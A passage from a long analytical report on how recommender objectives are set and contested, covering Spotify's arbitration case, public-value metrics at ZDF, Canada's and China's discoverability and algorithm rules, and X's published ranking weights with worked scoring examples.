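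This leaves little reason for anyone to pursue such a case. Capolongo estimated her losses at $5 to $21, while the filing fee for arbitration is $215. Koeltl replied that the court's fee is $405 and that an arbitrator can make the loser pay, and he attributed the lack of incentive to a Supreme Court ruling that lets companies exclude class actions. Spotify's terms also bar an arbitrator from granting relief that benefits anyone other than the two parties, so even if Capolongo won, Spotify would not have to change what it discloses to everyone else. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that the ruling may matter more than the original accusation, because it upheld a system that Spotify had designed for handling complaints about itself.

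A public authority can investigate without a subscriber's agreement. On 22 April 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent formal demands for information to Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, according to a client note from the law firm Benesch. His inquiry into whether they accept payment to promote music covers algorithmic suggestions as well as editorial playlists, according to Texas Border Business' *Probe Opened Into Spotify, Apple Music, and Other Major Streaming Platforms*. Benesch adds that the authorities may not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone or that listeners relied on what it said. The investigation could force Spotify to show an outsider how much a lower royalty raises a song's rank, though opening it doesn't establish that any of the five services did something wrong.

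## Objectives set by public mandate in Germany, Canada and China

YouTube, Facebook, Spotify and Deezer chose which values to build into their rankings, but in Germany, Canada and China, lawmakers or regulators have made part of that choice. A German treaty commits public broadcasters to recommendations that support open debate, a Canadian law aims to make Canadian works easy to find on streaming services, and Chinese rules require platforms to promote what the state calls mainstream values. None of these mandates includes a formula, so someone still has to turn a phrase such as "balanced diversity" into something a computer can count, and what a mandate means in practice depends largely on how they do it.

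### Germany: from a legal remit to metrics

A treaty between Germany's 16 states sets the remit of ZDF, a national public broadcaster funded mostly by a household fee. The current version took effect on 1 December 2025, according to Media Perspektiven's *Medienrechtliche Staatsverträge in der Fassung des Siebten Medienänderungsstaatsvertrages* (2025). It commits public broadcasters to serving society's democratic, social and cultural needs and to presenting a wide, balanced range of subjects and opinions (*Gesetz zum Reformstaatsvertrag*, Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, 2025). Culture, education, information and advice should all be noticeable on the first screen of a broadcaster's streaming service. ZDF must also build a shared technical platform with the other public broadcasters. Its recommenders should use little personal data and make room for open opinion-forming and broad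 public debate.

ZDF had worked on this problem for years before the reform. Its 2019 plan for online services, quoted in bidt's *Public service online offerings and internet-specific design tools*, already tied personalisation to a "balanced thematic diversity from information, education, culture and entertainment". A ZDF conference talk, *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), acknowledged that there is no easy way to measure values directly, so ZDF translates them into what it calls public value metrics. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) lists four of these metrics. The last column of the table gives an example of what each can miss.

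| Metric | What it measures | What a good score can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | How much of the catalogue the system recommends | Each viewer may still get only one genre |
| Novelty | How often it recommends niche programmes | The niche programmes may all be on one subject |
| Diversity | How varied the recommended programmes are | Varied subjects may come with similar opinions |
| Serendipity | How often it goes beyond a viewer's known interests | Random picks would also score well |

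A recommender can cover a whole catalogue without giving each viewer a varied selection. If ZDF recommended ten programmes to each of 100 viewers, with no programme repeated, it would cover a catalogue of 1,000 completely, even if one viewer got only crime dramas and another only football matches. In Spotify's podcast experiment, variety similarly rose across all users while each person's listening narrowed. The problem in the third row of the table is more serious for a public broadcaster. A system can diversify recommendations only by the attributes its labels describe, and the diversity of opinion that the treaty calls for is much harder to label than subject or genre.

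ZDF tracks these metrics alongside clicks and viewing time, but it has no fixed relative weights for them. Grün explains that their importance varies across the service and that there is no "one and only public service media algorithm". This is reasonable, since a viewer who has just finished an episode usually wants the next one, while the front page is a better place for surprises. But without fixed weights, nobody can look up how many minutes of viewing ZDF would give up for a given gain in diversity.

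In some places ZDF pursues diversity through exploration instead of a weight. It uses a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that mostly shows items that have done well so far but keeps trying others to learn how they do. ZDF tested one on its row of newly available programmes, which editors had been filling by hand, and another on the large teasers at the top of the front page, where automated picks for different groups of users appear next to editors' choices. Exploration gives niche programmes a chance to find viewers, but if the algorithm learns from clicks, those programmes still need clicks to stay on the page.

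The results look good, although ZDF has published few details. Early tests in 2019 led viewers to watch a far larger number of different programmes, including more niche ones. Simple rules requiring variety in the recommendations also improved the business figures. By 2023, automatic recommendations produced half of the viewing that began on the start page. Each day, about 20% of ZDF's catalogue was both recommended automatically and watched. The automated teasers showed 150 different items a day and got many clicks for their position. Grün called these first results, and his slides include no margins of error. ZDF also counts energy use as a value. In a preliminary test of two models for choosing the next video, clicks split 51% to 49%, though training one model took an estimated 99% less power than training the other.

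Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared several recommenders for the streaming service of ARD, Germany's network of regional public broadcasters. On past data, a modern neural network seemed to predict viewers' choices best. But in A/B tests, an older and simpler method, which recommends programmes similar to those a person has watched, did best on both engagement and public value metrics. So engagement and public value don't always conflict, and a broadcaster that tested only on past data could have picked a model that was worse for both.

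The main objection to ZDF's approach is that audiences may not want it. People may prefer a thriller to a documentary on pension reform, and they can switch to Netflix if the app keeps suggesting the documentary. This tension exists within the remit itself. Iordache (2025) found that public broadcasters' algorithms have to balance diversity against universality, the aim of reaching everyone. ZDF's defenders can point to the tests in which variety did not reduce clicks, or argue that a broadcaster everyone pays for has a duty to offer things that a market would not. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on demand, but it fails if hardly anyone watches. ZDF therefore needs evidence about what people gain from a programme as well as how many see it. Riemann's *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* examines the ZDF-Compass, an internal measurement system meant to supply that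 evidence.

ZDF answers to more outsiders than a private platform does. It explains its algorithms and their weaknesses on a public website, and Grün's rule is that everything "must be publicly explained, without any ifs and buts". Like the other public broadcasters, ZDF has a supervisory council, an administrative council and a director, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Its supervisory council, the Television Council, monitors whether ZDF fulfils its remit and publishes quality guidelines. The 2025 reform added a Media Council of six independent experts, who report every two years on all the public broadcasters. The broadcasters must also develop comparable indicators that take account of diversity of opinion and effects on public debate. The experts can't order a change, but if they find a fault, the broadcasters must discuss possible remedies, and the next report assesses what they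 did.

New online services and substantial changes to existing ones also need a "three-step test", the most open of these procedures. The Television Council asks whether the plan meets society's needs, what it adds to journalistic competition and what it costs. Outsiders get at least six weeks to comment, and approval requires two-thirds of the members present. The council opened such a test of ZDF's latest plans in March 2026. D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026), a joint response that Wikimedia's German branch also signed, called for user profiles that work across all the public broadcasters and collect little data. Changing only the recommender's weights, where the most detailed choices about values are made, would probably not trigger a test, since the treaty's main examples of a substantial change are a new overall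 direction or a new target audience.

### Canada: requiring an outcome without choosing the code

Canada's Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, extended broadcasting law to online services such as Netflix and Spotify. Under the amended law, they should clearly promote and recommend Canadian programmes in English, French and Indigenous languages. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), can impose conditions on how services present programmes, but the Act prohibits it from requiring "the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code", as quoted by the radio station CJME.

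These two provisions are compatible because many algorithms can produce the same outcome. Suppose the CRTC wanted Canadian titles to get 8% of the prominent places on a service's home page. The service could add a term for Canadian titles to its ranking formula, reserve places for them when it rearranges the final list, or have editors fill more rows by hand. To check the result, the CRTC would only need to count the titles that appeared in those places.

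The choice of what to count makes a large difference. In an invented example, a service shows one million prominent recommendations a month and doubles the share that goes to Canadian titles.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian share of the catalogue | 8% | 8% |
| Canadian share of prominent recommendations | 4% | 8% |
| Clicks per 100 Canadian recommendations | 3 | 2.5 |
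| Total clicks on Canadian titles | 1,200 | 2,000 |

The service would show no improvement under a rule about the catalogue, but under a rule about prominence it would show doubled exposure. Total clicks would be up by two-thirds, but the click rate would have fallen because the extra recommendations went to people who were less interested. A regulator that judged the service by its click rate would therefore penalise it for doing what the law requires. A prominence target is also flawed because a service could meet it by showing Canadian titles mostly to people who already watch them.

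On 21 May 2026 the CRTC (2026) issued its main decision on discoverability, after receiving 135 submissions and hearing 66 parties. It defines a work as discoverable if a service offers it and puts it where people can see it, even if they aren't looking for it. This covers recommendations, so a service can't comply just by returning Canadian titles when someone searches for them. Services should also place Canadian and Indigenous works in general categories and playlists, not only in a special Canadian section, and let people filter recommendations by features such as French-language content.

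The decision set no numerical targets. The CRTC explained that there is no accepted way to measure visibility across platforms, and that titles services promote as Canadian may not meet the legal definition. The regulator will negotiate the details with each service. Each company must measure how visible and how widely watched Canadian works are on its platform now, make specific commitments, and report on the results. The CRTC suggested measuring the number of recommendations shown, how often people click on them, and viewing or listening. If a company's measures don't work, the regulator can change its conditions. It plans a first general review after three years of reporting.

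This first step is cautious but slow. Six years could easily pass between the Act and any evidence that it changed what people see. The initial measurements are worth waiting for if the CRTC makes them comparable and has someone check them. Otherwise, each company will choose how the regulator measures it. The CRTC can demand information from companies, except information that could identify individual viewers or listeners.

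The CRTC regulates spending separately from discoverability. In 2024 it told online broadcasters to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenues to the broadcasting system (CRTC, 2026). On the day of its discoverability decision, it introduced a new framework for spending on Canadian programmes, which Blakes' *CRTC establishes new frameworks for discoverability and Canadian programming expenditures* outlines. Spending rules can't replace rules on visibility, because a service could pay for a drama and then make it hard to find.

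Foreign services generally opposed detailed requirements, telling the CRTC that they already promote Canadian works and that any conditions should fit the individual platform. Apple, Amazon and Google warned that having to label content could burden companies operating in many countries and interfere with their contracts with rights holders. Part of this complaint is convincing. Apple, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a producers' association all pointed out that no trusted source links programmes' international identification numbers to their official Canadian status, so every service has to work out for itself what is Canadian. The CRTC's answer is an industry working group on common data standards, which Amazon said it was willing to join. The remaining burden looks smaller, because large streaming services already need data on recommendations shown, clicks and viewing time to run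 their own recommenders.

Supporters reply that companies earning money from a country's audience owe that country something. Lana Payne, president of the trade union Unifor, said global streaming companies "must also contribute to the Canadian broadcasting system and help audiences find Canadian stories". Unifor also said the issue had played a significant part in ending trade talks with the United States. A foreign government may therefore have more influence over these rules than any single streaming service, and it has no particular reason to care whether Canadians find the recommendations useful.

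The courts may have to decide how far the CRTC can go. Streaming companies had already challenged the 2024 contribution in the Federal Court of Appeal, but that case was about money, not ranking. *A Stream of New Policies*, by the law firm Cassels, predicted that the May 2026 decisions would bring further legal challenges. A case about recommendations would be stronger once the CRTC had set conditions for a particular company, since the present framework mostly states expectations. The company could then argue that a high enough prominence target amounts to requiring an algorithm. The Act's wording seems to favour the regulator, because it rules out requiring a "specific" algorithm, and a target leaves the company to choose among many. Quebec also has a law on making French-language works discoverable, but CJME reported that its detailed rules did not exist yet and that broadcasting is a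 federal responsibility, which could invite another challenge.

### China: mainstream values and "information cocoons"

China regulates recommenders much more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. By then, other authorities such as the industry ministry had joined the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in being responsible for them, according to Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*. The stated aims, as summarised by the OECD (2025), include making sure recommendation services follow "the mainstream value orientation". In Chinese official language, this broadly means content in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

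The rules combine this political aim with protections that would be familiar in other countries. Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* lists bans on fake accounts, manipulated rankings and models that induce addiction, along with a right to opt out of personalised recommendations. Companies must also review how their algorithms work, give users some control over their personal profiles and refrain from price discrimination, according to China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file their algorithms with the authorities, which gives the state information about these systems that the public doesn't have.

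Each duty affects a different part of a recommender. The off switch lets users bypass the personalised objective, as opt-out rights in some other countries do. The ban on inducing addiction limits how far a company can pursue viewing time, but someone has to decide when long sessions indicate compulsion rather than enjoyment. Promoting mainstream values could mean giving approved content extra weight, demoting unwelcome content, or reserving places for editors' picks. This duty is so broad that a company has to guess how much promotion is enough, and it will tend to err towards more because the state can penalise it for too little.

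The off switch attracted the most enthusiasm. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS whose title celebrates that recommendations can finally be turned off, called the rules a global precedent suited to users' actual needs. It also discussed likely difficulties in implementing them. One difficulty is that few people use such controls on other platforms, and a switch deep in a settings menu is unlikely to be used much more.

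Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities began a three-month campaign in late November 2024 against common problems with platforms' algorithms. One target was the "information cocoon", a feed that shows people more and more of what they already like until they see little else. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, responded in January 2025 by promising ten transparency measures. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported that on 30 March the company announced a website explaining its recommender.

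The site describes a design much like those of YouTube and Facebook. Douyin predicts what users will do from signals such as likes, follows, shares and viewing time, according to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*. EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* reports that Douyin then combines several goals through what the company calls multi-objective modelling, which it credits with higher-quality and more varied recommendations. The company's content rules constrain the result. Pandaily's *China's Next Wave* reports that officials at an open day in April stressed that human oversight always guides the algorithm.

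Douyin's account describes the kind of objective the company uses but not how that objective weighs variety against predicted behaviour. A system could be called "multi-objective" even if its weight on variety were too small for anyone to notice. The account also describes a working system without comparing it before and after the campaign, so it can't establish how much the regulator's pressure changed the ranking.

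The clearest reported change was a new control on Douyin. On 22 May 2025, the Cyberspace Administration announced the results of its campaign and said Douyin now let people review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle and shopping app, had added an "Explore More" button to its own version of the control, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action* also records the announcement. As with Meta's topic controls, the company still decides how much these preferences count. The evidence that the tools widened anyone's feed comes from the regulator that demanded them and the companies that had to satisfy it. A convincing test would be a published comparison of the variety of what people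 watched, between randomly chosen users who were given the tools and everyone else.

That August, Beijing's internet authority went further. It ordered platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operation of their recommenders, and posted their answers on its official WeChat account, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Douyin and its rival Kuaishou were in the first group. Few governments have made companies publicly state what their recommenders are for, though an official summary of principles discloses much less than a list of weights that outsiders could test.

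The main objection is that the rules extend state control over speech. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) welcomed the draft's attention to misinformation, harm to children and unfair competition, and praised its combined controls on algorithms' data, behaviour and results. But it argued that the draft overreached by promoting mainstream values and demoting content that might upset the economic or social order. Defenders can reply that every recommender promotes some values, that a private company's preference for viewing time is no more legitimate, and that these rules gave users protections many other countries lacked. The first two points are sound and support public limits on recommenders, but they don't support limits that also protect the government from criticism. The off switch and the ban on addictive designs would work just as well without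 the clause on mainstream values.

That clause is also in tension with the campaign against cocoons. A feed that changes from only cooking videos to cooking, football, history and news has become more varied by subject, even if every news item takes the government's view. A platform can therefore satisfy both demands by covering more subjects while narrowing the range of opinions. ZDF's diversity metric could also miss a narrow range of opinions, but German law makes diversity of opinion part of the broadcaster's duty, so critics can hold ZDF to it.

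### Who may contest the value

All three governments claim to act for the public, but they give people very different chances to object. German state parliaments have to approve the broadcasting treaty, and anyone can comment during a three-step test. The experts on the Media Council are not bound by instructions, and two of the six come from the state governments. But under the treaty, the remit serves only the public interest and gives third parties no rights of their own, so an individual viewer can't use it to demand a different mix of recommendations. ZDF must listen to objections from the public, but its supervisory bodies hold most of the power to act on them.

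In Canada the companies are best placed to object. They can take part in the CRTC's hearings, argue over the conditions for their own service and go to court. Unions, producers, Indigenous groups and individuals also submitted views, and one commissioner, Bram Abramson, published a dissent from the May 2026 decision. Viewers who don't care whether a programme is Canadian have no organisation of comparable size, although they can vote for a party that would repeal the Act. Much of the detail starts with the company, as it does when the European Union requires large platforms to assess their own risks, but in Canada elected lawmakers have already named the outcome they want.

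Chinese authorities published a draft of their rules and changed the text before adopting them, but kept the commitment to mainstream values. Users can turn off recommendations, adjust their preferences or call Douyin's hotline about their own feed, but they have no comparable way to challenge what counts as mainstream for everyone else. A company that disagreed with the regulator would have to appeal to courts led by the same party whose values it was questioning. Nobody can therefore make the state explain its choice of values to Douyin's users, although Douyin has to explain its recommender to the state in more detail than ZDF or Netflix may ever have to.

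## X's publication of its ranking weights

X, the social network that Elon Musk bought as Twitter in 2022, published the working weights of its main "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. Outsiders can learn much more about a recommender from its weights than from the summaries of principles that Douyin and Kuaishou gave Beijing's internet authority. Anyone can now look up how much a predicted reply counts compared with a predicted like, but it is much harder to confirm that those weights produce the feed on a particular person's phone.

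### The 2023 release

Twitter first published parts of its recommender on 31 March 2023. According to Robison (2023), Musk hoped volunteers would help improve it. He also presented the release as radical transparency for users who suspected the company of "shadowbanning" them (hiding their posts without telling them).

The release included the engagement formula, a weighted sum of ten predicted actions. In the April 2023 version, as reproduced by PostEverywhere, a seller of social media software, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice as many as in that version. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release, which probably explains the difference.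 If so, Twitter halved the weight of a reply within weeks and outsiders could see the change, whereas Facebook had changed its weights for years before anyone outside could compare them.

CSMaP found that the published code omitted or abstracted key parameters, the data, and the models' inputs and learned values. It also found metrics on Musk's own account in the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that platforms adjust their weights often, so the published weights would stay useful only if Twitter kept them current.

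Musk had pledged to do that, as Social Media Today recalled in January 2026. But X replaced the 2023 ranker with one based on a large AI model and published no code for it until that month. Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, so for about two months, people who consulted the old formula were probably studying a system that no longer ranked their posts.

### Three releases in 2026

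On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and again every four weeks, with developer notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land (2026). X explained in the accompanying notes that the ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called this release "redacted", like the one in 2023. He told Engadget that such releases create a false sense that someone could use them for an audit (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The criticism was fair at the time, because the release showed that X multiplied predictions by weights but omitted the weights' values.

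In its May update, sixteen weeks after the January release, X (2026) added a version of the system that outsiders could run from start to finish. But the technology site Glitchwire pointed out that the weights and thresholds were still missing.

X added its ranking weights to the published code in August. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X also added the code for filtering posts and scoring spam, and the full code for training and running Phoenix, the ranking model. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down settings so that people could experiment without its servers. According to Global Dating Insights, the code was 10 to 15 times larger than in the previous release. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X put it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others reuse it. X hoped that outsiders would submit improvements, but a commenter on Slashdot's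 *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) objected that nobody could use a better version without X's users and their posts.

### From sixty predictions to one score

When someone opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and others that its models select as likely to interest them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reader's guide to the August code, Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that the viewer will, for example, reply, copy the post's link or report it, and a few are quantities, such as seconds of viewing. A post's score starts as the weighted sum of these predictions.

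The marketing firm Foreground Digital lists the main August weights in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The table compares some of them with the April 2023 weights.

| Predicted outcome | April 2023 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | 0.004 |
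| Negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute, −31.2 for a block |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in April 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. That suggests X now values replies less relative to likes, but the comparison is rough because a different model now makes the predictions.

The total then goes through five adjustments. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, which puts the post below every post with a positive total. Next, the system may lift one post by a little-known author to around 15th or 16th place. In August, a post was eligible if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and it had been seen fewer than 1,000 times.

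The third adjustment stops one author from filling the feed. The multipliers that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports fit this formula, where n is 1 for an author's first post in the batch, 2 for the second, and so on:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

A person's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The percentage never falls below 25%, however many posts the person writes.

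Fourth, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep only 75% of their score, so they must score a third higher to rank equally with undiscounted posts. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the older code, lists the same 0.75 multiplier for accounts the viewer does not follow and the same drop for an author's second and third posts. X kept both when it replaced its prediction model.

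Last, the system picks a set of posts that balances high scores against similarity to one another. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At 1, only the score would matter, and X has set it to 0.65.

This process leaves 50 posts, of which 35 reach the screen. The surplus allows for posts that fail a final check of whether X may show them at all. This check applies 26 extra rules to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of these rules rely on spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false alarms. A post can therefore reach its author's followers normally but be missing from everyone else's recommendations, which would look to the author a lot like shadowbanning.

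### Probabilities, not counts

Suppose two posts compete for a place in someone's feed, and they differ only in the predicted chances of a like, a reply and a report. The August weights give these results:

| | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
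| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.077 | | 0.053 |

Post A ranks first. On likes and replies alone, B would score 0.17 and A 0.10, but a 1 in 2,000 chance that this viewer will report B reduces its score by more than two-thirds.

The calculation does not use the number of people who have already liked or reported either post. Many people misread the August code on this point, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code on 14 August, the day after the release. According to Antipov, it states that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On average, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (234 ÷ 1,000 is 0.234, against 0.5).

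Comments in the code also explain that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. This makes it difficult to infer X's values from the list. For example, copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like. X might value it 40 times as much, or it might value the two equally and be compensating for the fact that people copy links 40 times less often. It's impossible to tell which without knowing how often people do each.

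The same problem affects the weight on viewing time, which looks negligible at 0.004 points per second. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that 125 seconds of viewing would match a like that was certain to happen, but likes are seldom certain. If the model's output is in plain seconds, six more seconds of predicted viewing would lift post B above post A.

Past actions still matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. Antipov reports that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. People who share a link to a post in a chat and report it together should therefore have little effect on its rank. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, because coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula. This view is better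 supported, since a description of one formula can't rule out effects elsewhere.

### The bonus for mutual followers

In July 2026 X changed its ranking to favour posts between mutuals (people who follow each other). Nikita Bier, then the head of product, called it a "small tweak". He said the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals, so people saw too few replies from friends, and the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of strangers. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reports that he also expected the change to help people find others with common interests.

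In the August code, X adds 15 to the weight on a predicted reply, raising it from 5 to 20, if the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original, not a reply or repost.

Suppose the viewer and post B's author follow each other, but the viewer and post A's author don't. B's reply term rises from 0.15 to 0.60, which raises its total from 0.053 to 0.503 and puts it well ahead of A. B would stay ahead even if the chance of a report were four times as high. A friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing. X therefore promotes conversation between friends more than it promotes friends' posts in general. Facebook did much the same in 2018, when it multiplied points for comments by how close the people involved were.

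Bier gave another reason for the change in August, when he responded to a study of 715 American users that criticised the weight on replies. The study had recorded people's feeds in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with the users' own stated values. Accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. The conflict was clearest in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, because people often replied to posts they disliked. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises this as mistaking outrage for interest.

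The study was observational and examined the feed before X introduced the current ranker, but Bier agreed with much of the diagnosis. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. He said X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

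Anyone can check part of this statement against the code. X added 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large, not fifteen. Bier probably just misdescribed the number, but readers could not have caught the mistake before X published its weights.

They can't check the tenfold fall in ragebait in the same way, because it would depend on how X defines ragebait and which users it compared, and Bier mentioned neither. The fall is plausible, since posts from friends may have replaced provocative posts from strangers. But the weight on replies to strangers stayed at 5, and the formula still doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one, so someone who regularly argues with a mutual about politics could see more of those arguments than before.

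### Changes since August

X has continued to adjust the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, tracked the weight on "not interested" from August to December. It went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the December release. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which suggests that X was making small adjustments to see their effects.

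Mick is right that "not interested" now lowers a post's score by more in absolute terms, but the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. In August a "not interested" had 86.4 times the weight of a like, and by December it had 78.7 times. It therefore counts for slightly less relative to a like, but for more relative to a reply between mutuals, which kept its weight of 20. A single weight means little without the others, so a platform that announced only that it had strengthened its negative signals could be telling the truth and still give the wrong impression.

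X also began to act against posts written to exploit the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in 2023 that publishing the weights could help people game the ranking. Two days after the August release, Foreground Digital was advising readers to write posts that people would copy and forward. In November, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post with the label for replies gets no points for predicted replies. People begged for replies long before X published the weights, so the labels are not necessarily a response to their publication.

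X also raised the follower limit for accounts whose new posts could be tried out on people who don't follow them. The limit was 1,000 in August and 50,000 in December, when a post could be tried out only on people who read its language. X had also written a rule, not yet switched on, that would cut a post's score by 70% for readers who don't follow its author if the post got more than seven reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks, a pattern X calls "negativity". Unlike the main formula, this rule would use counts of what people had already done.

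In October 2026 X planned a further change, to predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it. This would fit Musk's stated aim of maximising "unregretted" user time, although neither prediction measures regret. People can read an infuriating post to the end, or spend ten minutes on a thread and wish they hadn't. YouTube had the same difficulty with watch time.

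The negative weights are closer to a measure of regret, since someone who mutes an author presumably wishes they had not seen the post. However, they don't capture the regret of someone who feels bad about an evening on X but doesn't blame a particular author. X could ask about this in a survey, and its feed has a place for one in the 12th slot, but none of the 20 weights Foreground Digital lists is for a predicted survey answer. On the public evidence, X optimises for a mixture of reactions and time, and Musk hopes the result will be "unregretted".

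### What readers of the code can check

Readers of the August release can see which predicted actions have a positive weight and whether X applies special rules to certain posts. For instance, one filter removes some posts from recommendations because of Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it. Another rule, a label for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Readers can also use the release to disprove rumours. Some creators work hard to attract visits to their profiles, for example, but a predicted profile visit has a weight of zero.

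People who have read the code don't always agree on what it does. Antipov reports that the system discards posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls this too broad, because the age limit depends on where a post comes from. Such disagreements are fairly easy to settle when both sides can open the same file. AI has also made this kind of scrutiny practical for individuals, and Mick and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both used it to work through the code.

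With the August release, X started to test "Under the Hood", a tool that lets people check whether restrictions affect their posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). It provides a month's statistics on the labels that may have limited an account's visibility. The trial began with a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in that period. For someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts, the tool is more useful than the ranking code because it concerns their own account, but it still depends on X reporting its labels correctly.

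Much of what people want to know about the feed depends on the model's predictions, which outsiders can't reproduce without the trained model and real data. For example, the formula has no term for a post's political side, but it could still favor one side if the model predicted more replies to that side's posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, detected a political effect of the 2023 feed by experimenting on users, which they couldn't have done by reading the code. Running the August code on synthetic data shows how the parts fit together, but not what real users see.

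Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether X is running the code it published. Some settings vary between experimental groups, so two users may have different rankings on the same day. Other settings are missing. For example, Mick found that each time X builds a feed, it checks whether the top 200 posts are labelled as fishing for replies, but the public code omits the final switch that determines whether these labels affect the ranking. He guesses that the switch is on, because X would have little reason to look up labels it ignores. His guess is sensible, but users should not have to rely on a guess to know whether X still rewards posts that beg for replies.

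On 15 July 2026 Musk announced that X would publish all its code after a security review and invite third parties to verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered the For You feed, and the missing switch suggests that even this part was incomplete in December. Until a named reviewer publishes the results of such a check, outsiders have to take X's word that the published code matches the running system.

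A proper check would be technically feasible. A reviewer could choose a random sample of feeds that X had already served, obtain the candidate posts, settings and trained model behind each one, run the published code on them and compare the resulting order with the one X served. Some mismatches would have legitimate causes. For instance, X reuses scored posts for up to three minutes and moves ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. The reviewer would therefore also need records of those steps. X would have to let the reviewer choose the sample, because otherwise it could pick feeds that match.

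Even if the published code exactly matched the system X runs, it wouldn't show why X chose those weights, because it doesn't include the launch metrics X's managers use to decide whether to keep a change.

Readers of the public repository also cannot impose consequences on X. They can embarrass the company, correct its executives and submit better code, but X decides whether to accept any of it and can stop publishing at any time. It has already missed its own four-week schedule. The European Commission, which has brought proceedings against X, has legal powers that these readers lack.

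## Experiments that changed the feeds of randomly chosen users

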